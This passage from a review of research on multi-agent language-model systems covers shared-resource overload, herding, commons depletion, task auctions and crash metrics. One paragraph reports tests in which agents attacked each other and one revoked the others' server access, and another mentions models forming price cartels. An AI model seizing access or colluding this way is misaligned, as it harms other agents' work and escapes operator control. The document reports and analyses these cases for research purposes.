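### Five levels of sophistication

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested whether more sophisticated agents share a resource better. He was interested in devices that must make their own decisions, such as medical monitors sharing a wireless channel or electric cars sharing a charging station. His seven agents ran on language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. The models have 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Johnson chose them because they could run on such devices.

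In each round, every model reads how many agents tried in recent rounds, for example "3,1,2,4", and predicts the next number. Outside code adds up the probabilities of all numbers that are within capacity. Call this sum F. Each agent also has a disposition d between 0 and 1, and it tries to get a slot with probability

dF + (1 − d)(1 − F)

An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. An agent scores +1 for trying to use the resource when there is room, or for holding back when there is an overload. Otherwise it scores −1.

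Johnson compared five levels, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents:

1. Every agent tries with probability C/N, independently of the others. This level is a calculation and doesn't run a language model.
2. The agents have identical models and adjust their dispositions by reinforcement learning.
3. The agents have different models and always follow the forecasts.
4. The agents have different models and adjust their dispositions.
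5. The agents also join "tribes" of agents with similar dispositions, following rules in the outside code.

Levels 3 to 5 ran 20 times for 500 rounds at each capacity. With one to three slots, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. With four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overloads when capacity was plentiful. All five curves crossed at a capacity-to-population ratio of about 0.5.

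Tribes made overloads less common when slots were scarce and more common when they were plentiful. In a test with 15 agents, they lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at 0.40 slots per agent and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson attributes this to the sizes of the groups. Seven agents, for example, usually split into two opposed tribes of three and one loner. A tribe of three can't fit into two slots, but a tribe and the loner together fit into four.

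### What the coin already knows

The comparison with level 1 is less fair than it looks. Level 1 has the correct access probability built in. The agents at the other levels know neither the capacity nor how many agents there are, although the outside code uses the capacity to interpret their forecasts. An equally simple agent without that knowledge might just toss a fair coin, and for seven agents the two kinds of coin give very different results:

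| Slots | Overload rate if agents try with probability C/7 | Overload rate with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Which coin does better changes between three and four slots, where Johnson's curves cross. His most sophisticated agents, level 5, also resemble the fair coin when slots are scarce. With one slot, they overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, compared with 94% for the coin.

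The design makes this resemblance likely. At levels 4 and 5, the starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they average 0.5. If the models make similar forecasts, the formula gives an average access probability of 0.5 whatever the forecast. About half the agents then try for access, which is too many for two slots and too few to overload five. Johnson notes that with tribes, the number trying stayed around three or four even when there was room for more.

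This considerably weakens the claim in the title. The experiment shows that a coin with the right probability can beat more elaborate agents that lack that probability, but not that intelligence made those agents worse. A fairer test would give every level the value of C/N, or make every level learn it. The comparison between levels 4 and 5 is sounder because both used the same random seeds, but it tests a rule for forming groups, not intelligence.

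Johnson also reports that some individuals "profit handsomely" while the system fails. With one slot, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds at level 5. But staying away from an overloaded resource counts as a win. The resource had room in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least 76 of the 84 percentage points must have come from staying away. The winners were mostly going without the resource, not hoarding it.

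### Larger models in the same game

Mori and Johnson gave a similar game to commercial models, in 43 runs with three or four agents each. Unlike Johnson's agents, these were told both the capacity and the number of players. In games with four agents and two slots, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. If each agent had independently used the resource with a 50% chance, which matches the capacity, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

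Mori and Johnson suggest that the models reason alike and so ask at the same time. This can't fully explain the larger models' result, because they must also have asked too often. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to ask. If that happens in 72.5% of rounds, the average number asking is at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2, which is more than the two slots. For the smaller models, the same calculation gives only 1.6, so correlation alone could explain their result.

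The evidence that larger models are worse is thin because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the experimenters added randomness. In games with three large-model agents and one slot, the overload rate depended heavily on personality: it was 25% when all three were told to be cautious, 70% when all were contrarians, 81% when all expected recent trends to continue, and 89% when all were optimists. That range is more than three times the gap between large and small models, so a different mix of personalities could account for the gap.

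Some of these agents may have looked unsafe because they pursued the goal Mori and Johnson gave them, which was to maximise their own scores, not to prevent overloads. If three agents each try to use one slot with probability p, the expected number of winners is 3p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. The resource is then overloaded half the time, compared with 26% at p = 1/3. With four agents and two slots, both goals lead to p = 1/2, so this objection doesn't affect the comparison of model sizes.

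In Mori and Johnson's game, just under half of the agents across all runs asked for a slot in about 85% of rounds and seldom got one. A quarter of all agents asked so rarely that their longest stretch without a slot averaged 74 rounds. Anthropic's flooded job queue, where agents sent about 20,500 requests for each accepted job, is a more extreme case of asking too often. No agent in Mori and Johnson's game could hoard slots, because each slot lasts only one round.

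Takata and colleagues, whose work Mori and Johnson review, got a better result with 20 agents that could talk to one another. The agents formed social groups, and attendance settled only slightly above capacity.

### When too many competitors use the better model

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, examined how the value of a stronger model in the Minority Game changes as more players use it. Suppose that in some situation each weaker agent chooses side A with probability 1/2 + e, where e is small and positive and measures how predictable the weaker agents are. Each stronger agent detects this bias and chooses B with probability q, which measures its reliability.

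With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, 100 agents split as follows on average:

| Strong agents | Weak agents on A and B | Strong agents on A and B | Total on A and B | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 and 36 | 2 and 8 | 56 and 44 | B |
| 25 | 45 and 30 | 5 and 20 | 50 and 50 | Neither |
| 50 | 30 and 20 | 10 and 40 | 40 and 60 | A |

When there are only 10 strong agents, 80% of them win. When there are 50, they have become the crowd, and 80% of them lose. If f is the strong agents' share of the population, the two pulls balance when 2e(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, and solving for f gives

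f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)

For e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, f* is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A more reliable model reaches this threshold sooner, because its copies agree more often.

The strong agents don't have to lose beyond the threshold. If they divided themselves between the two sides, they could keep a shrinking advantage. To see which happens, Chong and colleagues ran a pilot with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A win scored +1 and a loss −1, and the agents saw which side had won the last three rounds. The edge in the table is the strong agents' average score per round minus the weak agents':

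| Strong agents | Share | Measured edge | Predicted if they act alike | Predicted if they divide up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The measured edge disappeared at a share of about 0.13 and had reversed by 0.55. Chong and colleagues estimated e at 0.039 and q at 0.737 in separate runs, which gives a predicted threshold of 0.14. The match may be partly luck, since the prediction's 95% range is 0.07 to 0.25 and each row of the table comes from only two or three runs.

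The reversal also doesn't prove that the stronger model predicted the other agents' choices. Six of the 11 agents are a majority, so they lose together if they all follow the same rule, whatever it is. A rule that ignored the weaker agents would have produced an edge of −0.28, almost the same as the measured value. The agents' choices were correlated through a common cause, since they applied the same model to the same history. Chong and colleagues call this herding, although the agents didn't copy one another.

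A group made up entirely of the stronger model lost 0.40 per agent per round, and a group of the weaker model lost 0.26. Eleven agents choosing by coin flip would lose 0.25 each, because the larger side always loses. The weaker model therefore did about as well as chance, and the stronger one did clearly worse. This is a cleaner comparison than Mori and Johnson's because every agent had the same prompt, but it covers only one pair of models and two or three runs of each group.

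### Random numbers that few agents used

If the strong agents lose because they act alike, private randomness should help. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a random number that no other agent could see, and told it to use the number however it liked or ignore it. The correlation between strong agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed with three.

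The strong agents' advantage didn't return. With six strong agents the edge was −0.24, from a single run, and a lone strong agent lost the small edge it had before. Few agents seem to have used the number to choose randomly between A and B. The strong agents' choices matched the obvious rule (A below one half, B above) in only 58% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Even agents that randomized properly would need to know how often to do it. In the example with 50 strong agents out of 100, each would have to replace slightly more than two-thirds of its choices with coin tosses before the group regained an edge. With 25 or fewer strong agents, tossing coins would only reduce their winnings. The right amount of randomness depends on how many others use the same model, and the agents in the pilot didn't have that information.

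### A forest that can run out

A slot in El Farol is available again in the next round, whatever happened in the last one, but many shared resources can suffer lasting damage. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes such a resource in one of its three games. Each of n players harvests from a common stock, such as a forest, and takes either a restrained share or double that. The remaining stock then regrows.

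If a full forest holds 100 units and every player is restrained, they take 50 units in total and the forest grows back to 100. If every player takes double, nothing is left and the forest never recovers. If only one player takes double, the next round's forest holds 84 units in a group of four and 99 in a group of 64. That player doubles its harvest in either group, so it has much less reason to hold back in the larger one.

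Willis and colleagues had three small commercial models write strategies as computer programs, with instructions to make half the strategies selfish and half beneficial to the group. This made groups of up to 256 players practical, because the models didn't have to answer in every round. Gemini's strategies managed the forest well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and public-spirited players, but in groups of 64 even its public-spirited strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare. Public-spirited strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every group size.

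Then the researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher scores:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared forest | 91% | 15% |
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster together | 57% | 23% |

Scores range from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. In groups of 64, most users ended up with selfish strategies in all three games. Small groups sometimes consisted only of cooperative users, who did well, and others then copied their strategies. If half of the users are cooperative, 6% of random groups of four contain only cooperative users, and practically no groups of 64 do.

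The results depend on how strongly users imitate success, although larger groups carried more risk throughout. Real users may stay with a familiar product, and real agents can communicate or change strategy in ways these fixed programs can't. The selfish strategies overuse the forest but don't hoard it, because they consume what they take.

Agents with one owner don't face quite the same temptation, because they all work towards one result, but agents with separate owners do. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested everyday tasks with shared resources, including a budget and a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped the agents share a budget.

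### Locks that nobody released

Developers' accounts contain a few cases that look more like hoarding. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) described the shared file at Cursor whose locks agents held for too long or never released. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. If a single lock was the only bottleneck, each agent would have needed it for a third to a half of its working cycle, because agents that each need a lock for a fraction h of their cycle can together do at most 1/h agents' worth of work.

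The other errors Lin lists suggest confusion more than stockpiling. Agents failed while holding a lock, tried to acquire locks they already had, and changed the file without acquiring the lock. An agent that kept a lock to avoid losing it would presumably know it had the lock and not try to acquire it again.

Cursor then dropped the locks. Any agent could read the file, and an agent's change failed if another agent had changed the file since it last read it. This was simpler and more robust, and agents could no longer hoard a lock. But they now avoided difficult tasks, which any of them could have taken, and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress.

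Dividing the agents into roles solved most of these problems. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers then ran at the same time on one project, and in close to a week they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor also tried using an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

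Anthropic tested five models by having teams of up to 80 agents build a game. Older models opened hundreds of requests to add code to the shared project, but few were accepted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview had far fewer conflicts, but only because each agent mostly kept to its own files. This might be hoarding if other agents needed those files, but it could equally be a sensible division of work. Only Claude Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still had a high proportion of their changes accepted.

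The three agents that had to translate one program into different languages came closest to the fear that drives panic buying. Each quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and attacked them while protecting its own work. Each attack gave the others another reason to attack. In some runs, one agent ended the conflict by revoking the others' access to the server. Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle.

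Even this isn't quite hoarding, because the winner used the server it seized. The agents also had incompatible instructions, which gave them a reason to fight apart from any shortage. If the agents kept seizing servers when there were enough for all of them, scarcity couldn't be the cause.

### Large teams that finished their work

Large teams of agents can complete long jobs without severe shortages. In the Fermat project that Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe, 1,000 agents finished the proof in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's earlier proof took dozens of agents 11 days and, according to Anthropic, about six billion output tokens. The larger team used a third as many tokens, or roughly two million per agent.

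Output tokens didn't increase in proportion to the number of agents, which rose from dozens to 1,000. This doesn't show that a larger team is more efficient, because the larger team also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved results from the first project. The total also doesn't show how evenly the work was spread, since some of the 999 helpers could have been idle while others did most of it.

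Coordination was also a problem in the first project, where early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work. A shared graph of unproved statements solved this by letting agents look up which pieces were ready. The larger team had less structure. One lead agent divided the work among the helpers, who tracked it in their shared database.

In a different kind of job, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and coordinate through a forum. They found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately in assigned places found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. About half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were in places the separate agents weren't supposed to search. When Anthropic counted only the places both groups had searched, the number of tokens used per flaw was similar. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, so coordination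 affected which flaws the agents found more than how many tokens they used per flaw.

Companies have more reason to publish a finished proof than a stalled project, so these cases don't tell us how often large teams fail. Some of the success also came from giving each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine, so that they shared less. The shortages in the earlier runs, where 100 agents shared one machine, could have come from overload or from some agents keeping memory and disk space they no longer needed. Separate machines prevent both problems, but an agent that runs short can't use spare memory on another agent's machine.

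## What goes wrong when modules bid for work?

An auction gives each task to the module with the best bid, so the task goes to the right module only if bids reflect how well each module would do it. In any auction, a module's estimate of its own performance can be wrong. Strategic bidding benefits a module only if it keeps the profit, and the bidders in *Agora* don't keep it.

### Two ways to charge the winner

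In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the type used in Spawn, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose a task is worth 10 to a module. Economists call this a private value if the module has the figure when it bids and other bidders' information wouldn't change it. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the module should bid exactly 10. If the highest rival bid is 8, a bid of 10 wins and earns 2. Any other winning bid also earns 2, and a bid below 8 loses the task. If the highest rival bid is 12, a bid of 10 loses the task and the module pays nothing, while a bid high enough to win would leave it 2 worse off. The module's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can't gain by bidding anything other than 10, whatever the others bid.

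In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a module to which a task is worth 10 earns nothing by winning with a bid of 10. To profit, it has to bid less than the task is worth, which economists call shading. If it estimates that the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, a bid of b wins with probability b/10 and then earns 10 − b. The expected profit, b(10 − b)/10, is highest at b = 5. But a rival to which the task is worth only 8 may bid 6 because it predicts higher competing bids, and then the task goes to the module to which it is worth less.

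*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews how much value an auction can lose when bidders offer less than the work is worth to them. When every bidder plays its best strategy, a first-price auction achieves on average at least 63% of the best possible value, or at least 86.5% if the bidders' values are independent. The paper still favours first-price auctions for markets in AI work, because they are simple and bidders needn't trust the platform to report the second-highest bid honestly.

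### From single tasks to chains of tasks

The value of one step in a long job depends on what happens afterwards. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) worked out when auctions between self-interested modules still lead to good decisions overall, in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*. In their framework, as in Baum's Hayek Machine, modules bid at every step for the right to act, and the winner sells the result at the next auction.

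Let Q be the expected total reward if a given module acts now and the best module acts at each later step. If winning is worth exactly Q to each module, then each module's best strategy in a second-price auction is to bid its Q, whatever the others bid. The module with the highest Q then always wins, and the whole system makes the best possible decisions. This result assumes that every module has the correct value of its Q, but a designer who knew those values would hardly need an auction, because they could select the module with the highest Q directly.

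Chang and colleagues therefore use the market to set the value. The winner receives any immediate reward plus the highest bid at the next auction. Honest bidding is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no module gains by changing its bid while the others bid honestly, but it may no longer be the best strategy if the others bid dishonestly.

The second-price rule also creates money in such a chain. If the top two bids are 0.9 and 0.5, the seller receives 0.9 but the buyer pays only 0.5, so the sale creates 0.4. The buyer could bid 5 and still pay 0.5, and the seller would receive 5 and learn to overvalue its own work. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Their remedy is to give every module an identical copy. If both copies bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal and the sale creates no money.

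Such bubbles appeared in training. Small neural networks learned to bid for moves along a chain of states, with a reward only at the right-hand end. When sellers received the highest bid and buyers paid the second-highest, the module that moved left came to bid more than the one that moved right. The version that learned fastest had copies of each module and gave sellers only what buyers paid.

Copies don't rule out every bad outcome. Suppose a step is worth 1 to one module and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and earns 1, while the second would have to pay 100 to win. Neither gains by changing its bid, so the wrong module keeps winning. Chang and colleagues argue that copies add the competitive pressure to break such patterns, and in one test copies did lead to a better result. In theory, though, the pattern can persist even with copies,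 because if all the other copies bid 0, none of them gains by outbidding 100.

### What current systems auction

*Agora* calculates bids from corrected confidence minus cost. Zhou and colleagues report a score of 93.3% on 30 competition mathematics problems, compared with 89.5% for the stronger of its two models. The difference is about one problem, and the 89.5% comes from an outside evaluation. The gain on 2,000 general knowledge questions is more convincing, at 71.9% against 68.1%. The auction barely helped on scientific programming (44.4% against 44.2%), probably because the data used to correct the models' confidence came from competitive programming.

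*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* describes SALE, a system in which four models of different sizes bid for tasks by submitting plans, which all four then judge. Compared with always using the largest model, SALE raised accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3% on web research and from 58.4% to 61.1% on coding, and it cut costs by 35% overall. Results got worse when bidders could not vote on their own plans, but an agent with something to gain from winning might score its own plans generously.

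*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided auction to match many clients with many agents at once. The system predicts the quality, delay and cost of every possible pairing, then picks the matching with the highest total value minus cost. Each client pays the cost of its service plus the gain that other clients lose because it takes part. Suppose an agent has one free slot, serving a client costs 2, and two clients value the service at 10 and 7. The first client gets the slot. Without it, the second would have produced a gain of 7 − 2 = 5, so the first pays 2 + 5 = 7, as in a second-price auction.

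This rule makes honesty the best strategy for clients. Liu and colleagues assume that agents report their costs honestly, because the platform can meter those costs. In a simulation of 100 rounds, honest bidders earned more than those that always bid high, always bid low or bid at random. The system saves money largely by sending follow-up questions to an agent that has already processed the conversation. Liu and colleagues report a saving of about 35% on one set of dialogues, but the saving is 27% when compared with a cheaper rival method in their results.

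Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, adapted the framework of Chang and colleagues to language models but dropped the copies. With perfect copies the winner's profit is zero, so an independent owner has no reason to take part. Their agents instead differ in cost, data or instructions, and a small neural network learns how much each should bid. The table shows the first-price version with the bidding method that worked best:

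| Test | Measure | One agent, same model | Auction | One agent, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News research | Success | 48.4% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| News research | Cost per task, cents | 0.035 | 0.102 | 1.060 |
| Questions needing two documents | Success | 84.8% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| Questions needing two documents | Cost per task, cents | 0.042 | 0.344 | 1.677 |

The auction's cost includes running a central model that rates, at every step, how useful each agent would be, so the system isn't fully decentralised. In the second test, the auction cost eight times as much as a single agent and was no more accurate.

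### Overconfident bidders win too often

Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time, but one reports 70% and the other 90%. If a system ranks them by confidence minus cost and their costs are equal, the overconfident agent wins every task. This doesn't lower the system's success rate, because the agents are equally good. But if the accurate agent instead succeeds 85% of the time and reports 85%, it still loses every task, and the system's success rate is 70% instead of 85%.

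Paying agents only when they succeed doesn't necessarily correct overconfidence. Suppose an attempt costs 30 cents, the lowest price wins, and each agent asks for the price at which it expects to break even. Two agents each succeed 70% of the time, but one reports 70% and asks for 42.9 cents, while the other reports 90% and asks for 33.3. The overconfident agent wins. If it receives its own price, it earns 0.7 × 33.3 = 23.3 cents on average and loses 6.7 cents per task, so it eventually goes broke. Under a second-price rule, it receives its rival's price of 42.9 cents and earns 30 cents on average, so it breaks even and can keep winning indefinitely.

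Fradkin and Krishnan measured this problem on 93 programming tasks. The six models they tested solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but the models' average confidence ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6%, but Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence was 92.9% and GPT-5.2's was 63.2%. In a simulated auction, Gemini 3 Pro won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

The two models didn't bid against each other. Each bid alone and won if its price was below a random limit between $0 and $1. The price included a $2 penalty for failure, so leaving token costs aside, a model with confidence p asked for

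2(1 − p)/p

At its average confidence, Gemini would ask for 15 cents, which is below the limit about 85% of the time. GPT-5.2 would ask for $1.16, which is never below the limit, so it could win only tasks on which it was more confident than usual. A model that correctly predicted 80.6% would ask for 48 cents and win about half the time. Underconfidence cost bidders more than overconfidence did in this auction. Gemini still earned the most, at 30 cents per task, while GPT-5.2 earned less than one cent.

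The distortion is clear in simulation, but the only live evidence is one noisy comparison. When all six models bid for 50 tasks, the system solved 29 in one run and 23 in another under nominally identical conditions. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more work and did it poorly. A central router that assigned tasks without bids solved 27, but its four-task lead over the lower-scoring run means little when the two bidding runs differed by six.

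### A buyer with no rivals

When modules sell half-finished work to one another, a buyer with no competitors can bid almost nothing. Suppose a job pays $1 on completion and each of its two steps costs 1 cent. If two modules can do the last step, each will bid up to 99 cents for the half-finished job. If only one can, it bids close to zero, and the module that did the first step loses its 1 cent every time.

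Gemp and colleagues simulated this with a network of translators in which each link between two languages had a single agent. Passing a text from French to English through Spanish cost 2 cents, and translating it directly cost 50. What happened to a buyer without rivals, and to the agent that sold to it, depended on the payment rule:

| Payment rule | Sole buyer pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|
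| First-price | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Second-price | Nothing | The buyer's full bid, with the platform paying the difference |
| Second-price, seller gets what the buyer pays | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the second-price rule, the platform had to pay as much as 88 cents per sale. Under the other two rules, the market collapsed backwards from the end of the chain. Sellers couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt. Their exit left other agents further up the chain as sole buyers. Those agents then cut their bids to almost nothing, which bankrupted the agents that sold to them.

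This is the clearest systemic crash in an auction-based design, because no single agent was faulty and each bankruptcy made others more likely. It also passes the test for inheritance, because when Gemp and colleagues added competitors with slightly different costs, value flowed back along the chain and the market recovered. Two of the four bidding methods kept the market going with two agents per link, and all four did with four agents per link.

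The crash happened in a simulation with small trained networks as bidders, and the designers removed competition from the start, so it doesn't show that a working market would crash. The bids were also based only on the current sale. A buyer whose bids took later sales into account would pay enough to keep its suppliers in business, since without them it would have nothing to buy.

Reliable competition also limits the milder waste from shading. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the guarantee rises from 63% to 82% if the second-best bidder always values the task at half the expected top value or more. The improvement depends on how often that competition is present. If two bidders reach 90% of the expected top value, but only nine times in ten, the guarantee stays at 63%. With four such bidders it is 74%, and with 16 it is 84%.

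Competition can't help if bidders learn badly. In the news research test, one learning method compared each profit with the bidder's recent average. As competition reduced profits, even a successful higher bid earned less than that average, so the bidders learned to bid lower when they needed to bid more. The market's success rate was 40.0%, lower than a single agent's.

### Early winners

An auction that relies on past results can shut out good modules through bad luck. Suppose it gives two modules one trial task each and then always picks the one with the better success rate. One module succeeds 90% of the time and the other 70%. There is a 7% chance (0.1 × 0.7) that the better module fails its trial while the other succeeds. The auction then never picks the better module again, so its success rate stays at zero. The same loop occurs in a mixture-of-experts router, except that there the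 neglected module misses training rather than further trials.

Evidence for this kind of lock-in is mostly indirect. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents outsource subtasks to cheaper contractors and choose a contractor at random in 10% of decisions. In a test with 240 real tasks, the system cut costs by 20.3%, but only by 1.9% when this random exploration failed. A quality threshold, rather than lock-in to early winners, may explain the difference. The system does a task itself unless some contractor meets the threshold, and the random choices bypass it. Without them, the threshold may have excluded nearly all contractors.

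*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a population of agents in which successful ones multiply and unproductive ones disappear. When its developers stopped adding new agents, average accuracy on a finance benchmark fell to 26.0%. When they kept adding new agents but stopped copying successful ones, it fell to 33.5%. Newcomers clearly mattered, but these figures don't show that early winners had driven better agents out. In *Market-Bench* (2026), a trading simulation with 20 language model agents, a small elite kept increasing its capital while most agents struggled to break even. This is also weak evidence that early winners drive out better agents, because differences in trading skill would produce the same pattern.

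SALE is a counterexample. It stores winning and losing plans, and an agent cheaper than the provisional winner can use them to submit a better plan. As this record grew, the smallest agent won a larger share of tasks. On the hardest coding tasks, the record lowered the largest agent's estimated contribution to the results from 66% to 30%. Past auctions helped the losers because every agent could learn from the winning plans. A private record, or a reputation score that only the winner can improve, would probably have the opposite effect.

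### Bidders that stop competing

Two bidders can both gain by agreeing not to compete. If a task is worth 10 to one and 8 to the other, the first normally wins a second-price auction and pays 8. If the second agrees to bid 0, the first pays nothing, and they can share the 8 it saved. The task still goes to the bidder that values it more, so collusion in a single auction mainly costs the seller. Collusion does more damage in a chain, where modules buy half-finished jobs from one another. If the buyers take turns bidding 1 cent, they deprive their suppliers of income, just as a sole buyer does.

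The danger of collusion in auctions inside AI systems is so far mostly theoretical. Bhatt and colleagues note that payments like those in IEMAS can be vulnerable to collusion, and Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work. Evidence from simulated consumer markets is mixed. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) cite studies in which simple learning programs kept prices high without communicating, and a test in which leading language models effectively formed price cartels. In their own simulation, sellers instead undercut one another until many went bankrupt.

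Copies of one model could be especially prone to collusion, because they might all work out the same low bid without communicating. That would weaken Chang and colleagues' remedy, which relies on copies competing with each other.

### What would a crash look like?

A single module can win all the work, for instance if it overestimates its abilities. The system keeps working as long as that module can handle the load. If it breaks down, all work stops, but that isn't a systemic crash.

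Another failure occurs when nobody makes an acceptable bid. This is how the translation market failed, and underconfidence could have a similar effect. In Fradkin and Krishnan's simulation, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-pro each won about 5% of auctions. If they had been the only bidders, at most 11% of tasks would have received an acceptable bid, although each model could solve about 80% of the tasks. This standstill would involve no chain reaction, and raising the price limit would end it.

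Prices could also collapse, as they did in *Agent Bazaar*. Five firms, each run by a language model, sold the same product for a simulated year. They set prices daily, and customers bought from the cheapest of the three firms they could see. With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut one another until prices fell below cost, and 87% went bankrupt. The survivors then charged 3.4 times cost. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 none did and prices settled at about twice cost. These figures come from three runs per model.

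Karten and colleagues compare this to the 2010 flash crash, but it looks more like an ordinary price war. There was positive feedback because each price cut led to another, but falling prices didn't force any firm to sell more. Since bankrupt firms couldn't return, the simulation couldn't show whether high prices would attract new firms and start the cycle again. Modules that bid for tasks and pay their own costs could get into a similar price war.

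The main tests of *Agora*, SALE and IEMAS measure accuracy, cost or speed in stable conditions, which leaves the risk of a crash untested. The main stress in the IEMAS experiments is dishonest bidders, and in Gemp and colleagues' experiments it is a lack of competitors. A harder test would double the demand halfway through, remove the most frequent winner, or delay the results that the system uses to judge its bidders. Delay is especially worth testing because IEMAS updates its predictions only after an agent finishes a request. If requests take long enough, the auction could keep sending work to overloaded agents and then avoid them after they have recovered, much as in Huberman and Hogg's model.

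## Which warning signs and safeguards work?

Developers rarely stress-test auctions and agent teams, so they have little idea how close these systems are to a crash. It would help to measure how concentrated the load is, how correlated the errors are, how strongly the system reacts to a small shock, and how long it takes to recover. Each of these measurements can look normal just before a kind of failure it doesn't cover.

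### Four measurements

To measure concentration, square each module's share of the load and add the squares:

H = Σ sᵢ²

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, H, measures how concentrated work is by adding up the squares of each module's share. 1/H is the number of equally busy modules that would give the same value. If one of 20 agents does half the work and the others split the rest evenly, H is 0.26, the same as if about four agents shared the work equally. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation of AI financial advisers, uses an H of 0.66 for chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of worldwide use. H doesn't measure whether agents make the same mistakes, so 20 equally busy agents can have a low H and still all be wrong in the same way.

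Correlation can be estimated from totals, without comparing every pair of agents. Rescale each agent's errors so that they average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, add them up across the N agents on each task, and call the average squared total Q. The squared total contains N squares, which average 1, and N(N − 1) products, which average the correlation c. Therefore

c = (Q − N) / (N(N − 1)) and effective number = N²/Q

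With 20 agents and Q = 134, c is 0.3 and the group is equivalent to about three independent agents. Kohli proposes this method for trades because firms could add up their clients' trades without revealing any individual trade. The method misses chain reactions among agents that start out independent.

A high correlation can also arise whether or not the agents influenced one another. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) isolates the effect of influence by running the same agents twice, once in a group and once alone with only their own earlier replies. The 25 agents, all running on one small model, discussed contested topics for ten rounds. The groups lost more diversity than the same agents did alone, and they ended up with more extreme opinions. In 53 runs, every agent that took a side took the same one.

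For the shock test, start two identical runs and add a small disturbance to one of them. Suppose a tester sends 10 extra requests to a shared server, and that run ends up with 25 more requests than the other, counting the original 10. The multiple is S = 2.5. Since S = 1/(1 − r), each extra request caused

r = 1 − 1/S = 0.6

more in the next round. A small shock misses reactions that have a threshold, such as a stop-loss order that does nothing until the price has fallen 3%. The tester therefore has to repeat the test with larger shocks.

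Recovery time is the number of rounds until a disturbance has shrunk to, say, 10% of its original size. If each round multiplies the disturbance by a constant r, recovery takes ln 0.1 / ln r rounds, which is about 3 at r = 0.5, 22 at r = 0.9 and 45 at r = 0.95. Recovery that keeps getting slower is a warning even if nothing has crashed yet. But fast recovery doesn't prove that a system is stable. When Youssefmir and Huberman let 2,000 simulated agents switch strategies more often, the system recovered faster from each burst of instability but had more bursts, so a tester should count bursts as well as measure recovery time.

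### Why agents can pass alone and fail together

A chain reaction depends on how strongly each agent reacts and on how much those reactions change conditions for everyone else. A test of one agent measures only its own reaction. Suppose that each agent on a shared server adds 0.045 to r:

| Agents | r | Total effect of one extra request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 1.05 |
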